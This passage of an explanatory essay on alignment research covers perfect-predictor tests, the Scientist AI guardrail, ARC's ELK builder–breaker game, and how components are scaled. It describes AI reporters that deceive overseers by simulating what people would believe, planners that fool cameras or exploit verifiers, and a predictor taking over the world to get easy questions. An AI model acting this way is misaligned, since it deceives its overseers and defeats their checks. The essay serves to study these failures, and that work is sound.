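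Finnveden considers three ways to fill the gap. Designers could take a universal prior, condition it on the training data and treat the result as the truth, but that makes the malign predictor correct by definition. They could ask how people would continue the text if they became very good at predicting it, but the definition also has to work for models far better than people. Finnveden himself suggests imagining every way history could have gone since some date, such as the creation of the internet, if quantum events had turned out differently. He keeps only the histories in which someone trained GPT-3 on exactly the same data by 2020. Most of these will contain further text that the researchers didn't use, and the perfect model gives each continuation the probability it has across all that text. He thinks this mostly works but finds it contrived.

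Another commenter said that even after designers choose a scoring rule, "prediction" doesn't specify an optimum, because the expected score depends on a prior. Designers can ask whether prediction is outer aligned under a particular prior, and under the Solomonoff prior it may not be. If perfection instead means being right about whatever actually happens, prediction is easily outer aligned, but it then becomes, in the commenter's words, "the whole inner alignment problem".

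### Choosing the questions

A predictor that always gives true answers can still cause trouble if its answers affect what it has to predict. Finnveden gives the example of a model that predicts everything a camera will see, while people act on its forecasts. Several different forecasts may each come true if announced, and the model might score best by announcing one that makes the world easy to predict, such as one that leads to everyone's death. Even the best possible predictor would have this incentive, so the problem doesn't depend on malign agents.

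Shah described a more extreme version. If the optimum means the lowest total error, and the model can affect the world in any way, the best strategy is to take over the world and then give itself only questions it can answer perfectly. Finnveden replied that the optimum should mean answering correctly whatever question comes up, because that is closer to what ordinary training rewards. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a small penalty but leads the training process to give the model ten easy questions. Training pushes the model away from that answer each time and doesn't credit the answer for the easy questions that follow. A robot trained by reinforcement learning would be different, because its rewards depend on the consequences of its actions.

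Shah tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its error. But developers often train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. He thought this selection could favour a version that steers towards easy questions, even if nothing within a single training run favours it. Whether a perfect predictor is safe therefore depends partly on how developers choose between models.

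### Two meanings of "perfect"

As with the imitation car, a scheme can pass or fail depending on whether "perfect" means giving true answers or drawing ideal conclusions from limited data.

| Scheme | With true answers | With ideal inference from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a trusted person | Acts as the person would in every situation | May act differently in situations unlike any in the data |
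| Pick the party plan with the highest predicted rating | Picks the plan that sounds best, which may lead to a bad party | Does much the same, given plenty of past ratings |
| Earn reward from a button | Seizes the button, if that would work | May leave the button alone, if nothing in the data suggests that seizing it would work |

The reward-button learner can fail with true answers and pass with ideal inference, while the imitator can do the reverse, so neither version of the test is always stricter. True answers are better for finding faults in how a scheme uses its predictions, because they remove every other source of error. To check whether the scheme depends on knowledge its data can't supply, ideal inference is better. A designer who runs only one version should at least report which one it was.

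### Scientist AI

This distinction matters in practice for a proposed system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes it as a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could account for the observations. Another answers questions with probabilities, taking into account how plausible each theory is. The safety case relies on these answers converging to the correct ones as computing power grows. The system is meant to become safer as its learned components improve, whereas most schemes become riskier.

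But computing power can bring the system only as close to the truth as its prior and data allow. As computing power grows, the system converges to ideal inference from limited data. If its theories include every possible program, that ideal is the predictor in the malign prior argument. More computing power could then make the system less safe, since a weak system might never find the long-running programs that contain agents. Using a narrower set of theories, such as those that people can read and check, would leave less room for hidden agents, but it might also leave out the truth.

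Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the chance of harm is 5% under the honest theories and zero under theories controlled by malign agents. If the guardrail averages the theories by weight, it blocks the action unless the malign theories hold more than 80% of the weight. It could therefore tolerate a fair amount of malign influence, but not the near-total control that Xu's estimates make possible.

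A more cautious guardrail could use the highest estimate from any theory with at least a billionth of the weight. An honest theory would then still count if it were up to about 30 bits longer than its malign rivals. A commenter on Xu's post also put the limit of such safeguards at about 30 bits. But any far-fetched theory with a billionth of the weight could also block an action. Kosoy raised the same problem about an AI that pauses whenever its hypotheses disagree. If it pauses for every small conflict, it will always be paused. If it ignores small conflicts, the malign hypotheses may have so much weight that it ignores the honest one too.

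## How does builder–breaker research use the test?

In the tests described so far, the tester picks an idealised predictor in advance. The builder–breaker method leaves that choice to an opponent, the breaker. A builder proposes an alignment scheme, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. The breaker may choose whichever inner workings of the scheme's learned components hurt the scheme most, as long as the result is plausible. If the described failure stands up to scrutiny, the builder needs a new scheme.

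Christiano set out the approach in *My research methodology*, where he played both roles himself. He wanted a training algorithm that would rule out egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The algorithm had to work whatever neural networks turned out to learn, so a single plausible failure story was enough for him to reject an algorithm. This standard is strict, but stories are quick to test because they can involve very simple models, since the algorithm is supposed to work for those too.

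Christiano also rejects uncompetitive algorithms, so each round starts from an unaligned benchmark that the aligned version must nearly match. Without this rule, the builder could always win by proposing an AI that does very little, and developers would have a strong incentive to build the benchmark instead.

The game can end in two useful ways. The builder may produce a precise algorithm that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments. Or the breaker may find a simple case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of, which would help explain why alignment is hard.

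### The SmartVault

Later in 2021 Christiano applied the method with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted footage would get the highest rating.

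This scheme has the same weakness as the party-planning assistant. With a strong enough predictor and planner, the best-looking footage may come from a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The prediction is correct, because the camera will show a diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but a better planner might fool those as well. Christiano and colleagues also dislike adding more and more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

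They would rather question the predictor. To predict what the camera will show after a complicated theft, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. So they add a reporter, a learned component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were honest, people could reject any plan that got a "no", even if they didn't understand how the plan worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter to answer honestly.

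The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people label only the cases they are sure about. The builder hopes that the reporter will learn to describe what the predictor represents, and will keep doing so when a stronger AI operates the vault.

### Two reporters with the same score

To break this proposal, the breaker supposes that the predictor is a large Bayes net. Some of its variables stand for the actions and the footage, and others for things in between, such as the voltage on a wire. The breaker also supposes that the people who label the data have their own Bayes net, with variables such as "where the diamond is".

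The builder hopes that training will produce a direct translator, which works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The translator would search these for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault.

But training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter uses only the actions and footage from the predictor to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance of theft before watching the footage, and that only 1% of thefts would leave the camera showing a diamond. If the footage shows a diamond, their estimate of the chance of theft falls to about 0.1%. But the predictor's variables represent a rewired cable and a 95% chance of theft. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the direct translator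 answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

Both reporters answer every question in the training data correctly, so the data can't determine which one training will find. Predictable labelling errors would favour the human simulator. If 1% of the labels were wrong, it would reproduce the errors and score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99%. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, which gives the builder the best possible chance.

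To win, the breaker needs a wrong answer to a question that the predictor understands. The answer must be unambiguously false, and the predictor must "know" that it is false. In practice, this last condition usually means that the predictor correctly forecasts an event's visible consequences while the reporter denies that the event happened. A fake diamond in the vault meets all these conditions, but a philosophical puzzle about whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond would not.

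The builder may also dispute the story by asking for more details and looking for a contradiction. One objection is that real neural networks aren't Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network might well reason like one about some parts of the world, and that messier reasoning would probably make honesty harder to train. Christiano adds that he has never seen a scheme that needs complicated models to work. He does accept the objection that a story is unrealistic if it depends on the model being too weak to use language or to understand roughly what people want.

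ARC holds out for a scheme that survives every such case mainly because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another.

### Labels from someone who knows the trick

The human simulator does well because nobody labels a case that would fool a person. The builder therefore has a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage.

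Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, any of which a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. An observer who checked three vulnerabilities at random would find the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates the observer would get most of these cases wrong, while the direct translator would get them right whenever the predictor had recognised the trick.

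The breaker's first reply uses an idealised reporter. A person can understand number 9, so the observer would recognise the attack after considering it. A reporter that did perfect inference in the human's Bayes net would still be a human simulator, but it would consider all hundred vulnerabilities and match every one of the operator's labels.

However, perfect inference in a model that covers everything a person knows about the world is computationally intractable. For example, it would require decrypting any encrypted message that came up. A builder could fairly object that no training run will ever produce this reporter.

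The breaker replaces perfect inference with best-effort inference. The new reporter reasons in the human's Bayes net as well as it can with the available computation. It sometimes misses the operator's tampering but, according to Christiano and colleagues, only when the predictor misses it too. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, can pass on only what the predictor has worked out, so it gets those cases wrong as well. Again, nothing in the training data favours it over the new reporter.

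The impossible reporter was still useful because it exposed a weakness in the operator's labels. They never go beyond what a person could understand, so training on them can't penalise a reporter for staying within human understanding. The bad reporter can exploit this without being perfect, as long as it is as accurate as the honest one. This requires a new assumption, debatable but not impossible, that the reporter can reason in the human's model about as well as the predictor reasons in its own. If the predictor were much better than the reporter at noticing camera attacks, the operator's labels would still favour the direct translator.

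The failure appears when a stronger AI runs the vault. It might use a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone watching. The best-effort reporter then finds nothing wrong, because the human's model doesn't contain that fact.

### Teaching people what the predictor knows

The builder's next idea is to improve the human's model. People already do this by reading, running experiments and proposing theories, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could make it much faster. The assistants might themselves be misaligned, but several proposals address this, including debate between AIs and iterated amplification. The breaker grants that these work. The operator can then learn about the transistors, use them to attack the camera and label the result correctly.

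This time the breaker objects to the cost. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which doesn't have to make sense to anyone, whereas science improves human understanding through steps that people can follow. There is no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost far more to train.

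If it cost fifty times as much, the builder would have to stop long before people understood everything the predictor had learned. The bad reporter would do best-effort inference in the best model people could reach within the budget, and it would match every label they could produce. The reporter would still miss any attack that relied on something outside that model.

This counterexample works only because the scheme has to be competitive. With no limit on spending, science might eventually match the predictor. The size of the gap is also an empirical question, and Christiano expects any eventual scheme to depend on some quantities researchers will have to measure. It matters a great deal whether alignment adds 1% to a system's cost or multiplies it many times over.

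### The simulation that had to contain itself

If gradient descent is much more efficient than science, perhaps people could use something like it to improve their own understanding. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches through possible changes to the human's model. Another learned component predicts how well people, helped by AI assistants, would forecast the footage after adopting each change. The search keeps the best change, and the operator uses the improved model to run the vault and label the results.

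Christiano had already described a failure story for this approach in *My research methodology*. Suppose the best model describes the world entirely in terms of atoms. It simulates every atom, including those in the computer that stores the footage, and reads the footage off the simulated atoms. A useful model would also explain how atoms make up diamonds and burglars, but the search would keep that explanation only if it helped the model score better.

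The search scores each model by how plausible it is before the data is considered and how well it predicts the data. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe how atoms make up a diamond. Adding this description makes the model 2⁵⁰⁰ times less plausible initially and doesn't improve its predictions, because the atomic model already predicts every pixel. The search therefore leaves the description out, and people end up with an excellent model of the footage that includes no description of diamonds.

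Christiano then noticed that his story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail.

His revised story no longer assumes that the AI simulates everything. A real AI has to reason about some parts of the world with rough, high-level rules, but it could still describe other parts in terms that are lower-level than any people use, or alien to them. Wherever such a model predicts the footage without human concepts, explaining those concepts still takes extra bits and doesn't improve the predictions. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the impossible amount of computation that the original story needed.

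The repair makes the story less certain. An AI with limited computing power benefits from shortcuts, and "diamond" is a useful one for predicting what a camera in a vault will show. Whether the best model within those computing limits would do without it is a question about real models. Christiano admitted that closer inspection might reveal further inconsistencies, but he had thought about the story enough to believe that something like it could happen.

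The ELK version of this counterexample is more general. A model's ontology is the set of things it treats the world as being made of, and an ontology mismatch arises when the predictor's ontology differs from the human's. Christiano and colleagues think an AI that reasons purely in atoms is a helpful picture but unlikely, and they worry more about messy mismatches. Even in 2021, researchers who looked inside large language models found some calculations they recognised and many they didn't.

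An ontology mismatch needn't be hopeless. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the code by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people given the code might need only a few years to find themselves in it. The right correspondence might then seem obvious. The builder still has to describe how people would recognise that correspondence in any model they might receive. Until then, an ordinary search for a reporter could turn up another human simulator.

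### Penalising the wrong reporter

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder can look at how they compute their answers. During training, the next proposals penalise some feature that the human simulator should have and the direct translator should lack.

Penalising complexity may work for modest predictors, but it is not robust to scaling up. The human simulator has to contain the human's entire model of the world, which stays the same size however large the predictor grows. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions may get longer as the predictor grows. If the human simulator takes a billion bits to describe, and a translator for a modest predictor takes ten million, the penalty would select the translator. A translator for an enormous predictor might take ten billion bits, in which case the penalty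 would select the human simulator.

A penalty on computing time is harder to break, partly because the breaker gave up perfect inference earlier. Best-effort inference may take more and more work as the system improves, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The breaker has to assume that the training questions don't require much difficult inference. Encryption doesn't help the builder here, because neither reporter could decode a well-encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever set of training questions might still give the direct translator the advantage, but left the question open.

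The builder can also penalise a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes late. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator should have to wait for the finished footage, in case it contains a clue that a person would notice.

The breaker replies with a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, though whether it will be stolen is still uncertain. A reporter that stops when it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than an honest one.

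The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator fits only one predictor, whereas a human simulator needs only the footage and so should work with many. The human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and answering nonsensically if the predictor is the wrong one. This check takes few extra bits if the predictor has a short description, which even an enormous predictor can have. A model of physics, for example, might contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

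The last of these proposals compares answers across many situations. If a reporter mentions tampering only when people could have spotted it, that pattern is suspicious even if each answer looks fine separately. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes its false answers consistent with one another. The proposal still helps the builder, because this reporter may have to consider a huge number of other situations before it answers, and answering honestly might take less work.

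The exchange ended without a solution. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress towards one by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. They didn't know whether identifying the predictor's ontology was half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth of it. The Bayes net also leaves out learned processes with their own goals, which real predictors might contain.

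### Christiano's odds, and who decides what is plausible

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment scheme that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. Such a scheme could still be unsafe, because he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it rather than a proof of safety. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

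He based his optimism on what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions". He had felt much less hopeful ten years earlier and thought he had made a lot of progress since. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science often have either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one, and he thought worst-case alignment was similar. He also felt that people ought to be able to avoid egregious misalignment if they knew what they were doing.

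One commenter objected strongly to this last intuition. The post had originally described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, but the commenter thought it was the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Christiano reworded the passage but kept the intuition. He compared the failure to a malicious zip file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but programmers should be able to prevent it without first settling how compression works. The comparison supports looking for a solution, but it is little evidence of how likely anyone is to find one, because programmers have already written software that unzips files safely and nobody has written the equivalent for alignment.

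Rohin Shah liked the method but asked how anyone could tell when a failure story was convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. People had pointed out a hard case for iterated amplification early on: translating between two languages with helpers who each know only one of them. Christiano hadn't switched algorithms then, and Shah wanted to know what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", so his bar for accepting one is low. He thought it had probably always been possible to tell a failure story about iterated amplification, but until around mid-2017 he had hoped it wouldn't need too many big changes.

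Shah illustrated the problem with a low bar using a story that fits almost any scheme. The designers overlook some circumstance, and training produces a rule of thumb that works in every case they considered but fails in that one. The circumstance then arises, and something terrible happens. Nobody can rule this out, so if the story counts, every scheme fails and researchers learn nothing from the game.

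Christiano agreed that this is where he starts. He then asks what the rule of thumb is, and why it would lead the AI to kill people in that situation. Sometimes the answers contradict each other, and he drops the story. He can't specify every parameter of an imaginary neural network, so at some point he has to stop asking for more detail and admit that the story seems plausible enough. Shah didn't think he could reproduce those judgements himself, but he didn't present this as a criticism of the method.

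Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a partial safeguard, that a story may stay vague only if its author could make it precise on request, just as mathematicians leave out steps they could fill in. This can work, since adding detail to the physics story exposed a real contradiction. But Christiano invented that story, found the flaw, repaired it and decided that the repair was good enough. Shah's objection applies to that last step, and the safeguard doesn't specify when to stop adding detail.

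### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

No winner solved ELK. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it dealt with every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of prize-winning proposals.

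| Proposal | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI | The reporter hides a code for the second AI in answers that people can't check |
| Require similar situations to get similar answers | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
| Let the reporter see only a little of the predictor's internal state | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than what is true |
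| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact version may keep only what matters in the human's model |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, and simulating a human may be the easier way to report on it |
| Have the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor may get useful work out of that AI by describing an invented world |

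The second proposal came with an appealing example. A thief puts a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera, for one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up and comes down in about two thousandths of a second, between two camera frames, and no person could notice. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. A penalty on sudden changes would catch the human simulator, but only if similar situations also look similar inside the predictor, and nobody knew how to guarantee that.

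ARC separated prizes from honourable mentions partly by how much more the breaker had to assume. If the reporter could hide a code in its choice of wording, ARC thought the breaker needed no substantial new assumption and gave the proposal an honourable mention. If the proposal blocked such tricks and forced the reporter to hide its code in subtler choices, such as how it described the far side of the moon, ARC counted that as a further pessimistic assumption and awarded a prize. Judging plausibility by degree in this way is more informative than a simple pass or fail.

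The contest also gives some evidence about Shah's worry. ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted, and was surprised by how often different entrants had the same ideas, so outsiders could evidently learn to play the builder. Judging the entries was harder. ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, even though its own staff had written the rules.

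### A theorem about honest reporters

Four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of these stories with definitions. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra symbols for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe, and arrows into the score show what the score depends on. In an ELK problem, the score can't depend directly on a hidden fact, such as whether the diamond is there, because the people who assign the score can't observe that fact.

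Friedl and colleagues use the diagrams to distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem a good way to train honesty.

They prove two results about "evaluation simulators", AIs that give whatever answer their evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI could learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This is the mathematical version of the 1% of bad labels. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between optimal AIs may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. Suppose an engineer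 correctly labels thousands of simple programs as working or broken. An AI that learns to recognise broken code and one that learns to predict the engineer's opinion get the same score. Their answers differ only when someone submits a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second result is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that a dishonest AI is possible, not that it is likely, and it covers only training methods that don't favour one AI over another when both behave equally well. ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to create such a preference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The result is better read as a proof that the breaker's opening objection was correct and that the builder was right to look beyond behaviour.

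The formalisation is also more idealised than ARC's later rounds. The AIs behave optimally in every situation and make perfect use of their models of the world, so the formalisation has no equivalent of the step from perfect to best-effort inference. They also describe the world with the same variables as the people who question them, which rules out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and leave both ontology mismatch and any solution to later work.

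### What ARC does now

ARC no longer organises its research around ELK. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls having found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then ARC had moved to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presents it as the claim that a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can, by using the structure of the thing being studied.

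In ELK, samples of good behaviour can't distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator that people haven't yet caught out. Similarly, random tests will usually miss a very rare catastrophe. ARC wants to estimate the catastrophe rate from the model's internal workings, without having to see one first.

Michael Winer gives the fullest recent account in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published in June 2026. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the usual idea is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In his example, the task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

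Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling assumes the remaining numbers are similar, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic method starts from an argument for expecting an average of zero and treats each score as no evidence about the others. It therefore divides 40 by the full billion and gets about 0.00000004. If the argument is wrong, this estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC is betting that somebody could then find a better argument and use it to correct the method.

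The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights more efficiently than sampling, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are much harder, because training gives their weights structure that random networks lack. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

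ARC plans to look for the structure while training is creating it, partly because of an earlier breaker argument. Some ELK entrants had proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether another program could easily adapt it to predict people. ARC answered that somebody could scramble the simulator so thoroughly that nobody could extract anything useful from it. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled this way. If a finished network could be too, studying its weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

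Other parts of the plan are less developed. ARC once hoped to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would deal with the human simulator directly. Winer says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has written about other difficulties. One, from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that an explanation of a model's good performance has to cover any scheming inside it, even if the scheming contributes nothing to that performance, without wasting effort on countless other irrelevant details. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC wrote that it now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

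Christiano returned in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so if gradient descent can produce a capable network, a similar search could explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not.

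Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. His earlier estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it was for a scheme that looks sound on paper, while the new one is for tools that work efficiently on trained models, with a deadline. He also guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC's work is meant as a backup for that case. Even if the methods don't break down, he thinks developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

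The new programme is easier to prove wrong than a collection of failure stories. A kind of network for which sampling beats every mechanistic method would refute the matching sampling principle. Researchers would have to agree on which methods count as mechanistic, but they would not have to judge whether such a network was plausible. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

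## What if the parts are weaker than assumed, or unequally strong?

Garrabrant's other two criteria concern whether a scheme still works when its components are weaker than it requires (scaling down) or unequally strong (relative scale). Both matter for a scheme that does well with a perfect predictor, because in practice it will never have one.

### Errors that multiply

Garrabrant illustrates scaling down with his system that predicts people and takes only actions they would approve of. If its predictions are poor, it follows the wishes of people who don't exist. He adds that errors may multiply when the system stacks many predicted people, until it pursues what looks like a random goal.

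A designer might chain predictions of people together because nobody can judge a complicated plan alone. One predicted person could pass a question about costs to a second, who passes a question about materials to a third. Suppose the final answer depends on 100 such predictions, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each prediction could be wrong only about once in 10,000 times.

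One error needn't ruin the result, since another predicted person might notice it. But if the errors come from a blind spot in the predictor, all the predicted people will share it and nobody will correct the errors.

Searching for the best plan makes the predictor's errors more harmful. Suppose a real person would give a thousand mediocre plans 50 points each and one good plan 75. The predictor rates the good plan correctly, but its errors on the others have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate among the mediocre plans will then average about 82, so the system will almost always choose one of them. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that estimate would average about 53, and the system would choose the good plan. The system could choose a harmful plan in the same way if the predictor overrated it.

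Garrabrant doubts that designers can keep a system working when it scales down, but thinks they may be able to make it fail gracefully. The imitator that asks for help does something like this, because it hands over more decisions when it has less information about the human. A weak version would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't be dangerous as long as one of its models of the human is accurate.

### A goal that takes an exact simulation to work out

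Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a goal that depends even more on good prediction. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value, instead of a list of values. In Christiano's procedure, a simulated person in a favourable environment would think the question over with enormous resources, and whatever they finally decided would become the AI's goal. The full definition is a computer program that would output the value of any outcome if somebody ran it for an absurdly long time.

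Christiano offered this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

An AI with unlimited computation could run the program and read the answer, but a real AI would have to guess. Some guesses are easy, since hardly anyone would conclude after long reflection that the AI should poison the water supply. But an AI might be capable enough to acquire power and not capable enough to reason reliably about such an abstract definition. The definition also specifies only the exact answer, so it provides no standard for judging approximations.

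The goal may also have trouble when the parts are very strong. The procedure represents the person by the simplest program that reproduces their recorded behaviour, and the malign prior argument is about the dangers of that kind of search.

Christiano and colleagues tried a less demanding definition of the AI's goal in their work on eliciting latent knowledge. It uses predictions about people living in the real world under the AI's protection, and forecasts that any power-seeking AI would need to be good at anyway. An AI capable of gaining power should then also be able to work out its goal. One reader doubted this, because people who keep delegating to their future selves might end up in a very unlikely future, and an AI can gain power without being able to predict what people in such a future would say.

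### Can developers just measure the components?

One commenter on Garrabrant's post cared less about scaling down than scaling up, because developers can test whether a component is too weak. The commenter saw no strong reason to worry about a component that tested well above the level the scheme needs.

This reply works for many schemes. Developers can wait until a component is good enough, and later upgrades will only add to the margin. It works less well for long chains of predictions. About 300 tests without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. The tests also have to resemble the cases that matter, and nobody has the right answer against which to test a prediction about centuries of simulated deliberation.

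Adam Shimi also gave scaling down little weight at first. He saw it as a criticism of schemes that work in the limit, and nobody had a scheme close to that. He changed his mind in 2022, when he decided that the criterion was about reductions, meaning arguments that solving some other problem would also solve alignment. One such argument is that if researchers understood everything that happens inside a model, they could catch every problem before it did damage. Shimi asks whether the argument still works if their understanding is only very good. If it doesn't, interpretability research is still worth doing, but researchers shouldn't drop everything else for it.

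Shimi applies the same test to the idea that an AI aligned with one person could work out how to align many AIs with many people. That may be true of an AI that has fully learned the person's values and pursues them, but it is less clear for one that just follows instructions without killing anybody. He thinks people will achieve the second kind much sooner.

This stretches the criterion, because the weak part is now the researchers' method rather than the AI. A commenter objected that no approach could survive flaws in the approach itself. Shimi replied that he wasn't asking for that, but was objecting that these reductions rely on solving an extremely ambitious version of the other problem, which nobody is working on and people may well fail to solve.

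Another reader suggested imagining that one part of a scheme barely works, however implausible that is, and asking whether the other parts would exploit its weakness. This is similar to Garrabrant's question about relative scale.

### A suggester that outgrows its verifier

Garrabrant imagines a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. An agent that trains against a fixed reward model can exploit the model's weaknesses in the same way. A strong verifier with a weak suggester usually does less harm, since it just rejects most of the plans.

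The four-step test can miss this failure because it idealises every component at once. A perfect verifier would detect any deception that a perfect suggester might devise. To expose the problem, the tester has to idealise the suggester and leave the verifier as it is.

The commenter who favoured measurement was ambivalent about this criterion too, since developers often have strong evidence about how two components compare, and sometimes theoretical reasons. The commenter's own scheme probably needed only the assumption that one more training step doesn't make a model much better. A copy saved at step 1,000 would then be nearly as capable as the model at step 1,001 and could reasonably supervise it.

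Garrabrant answered that the assumption might not be enough in an asymmetric game, where the two sides need different skills. Training might improve a model's suggestions faster than its ability to find problems. The assumption doesn't rule this out if it only compares two versions of a model at the same task, and it is probably too strong to be true if it compares different tasks. The commenter agreed that asymmetric games were the interesting case and that designers can rarely rely on such a weak assumption.

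In a comment under Garrabrant's post, Shimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two criteria. He saw no general reason to expect components to differ much in power, especially when developers train both in the same way. This is partly an empirical question, and researchers have measured how models compare when they play both roles.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

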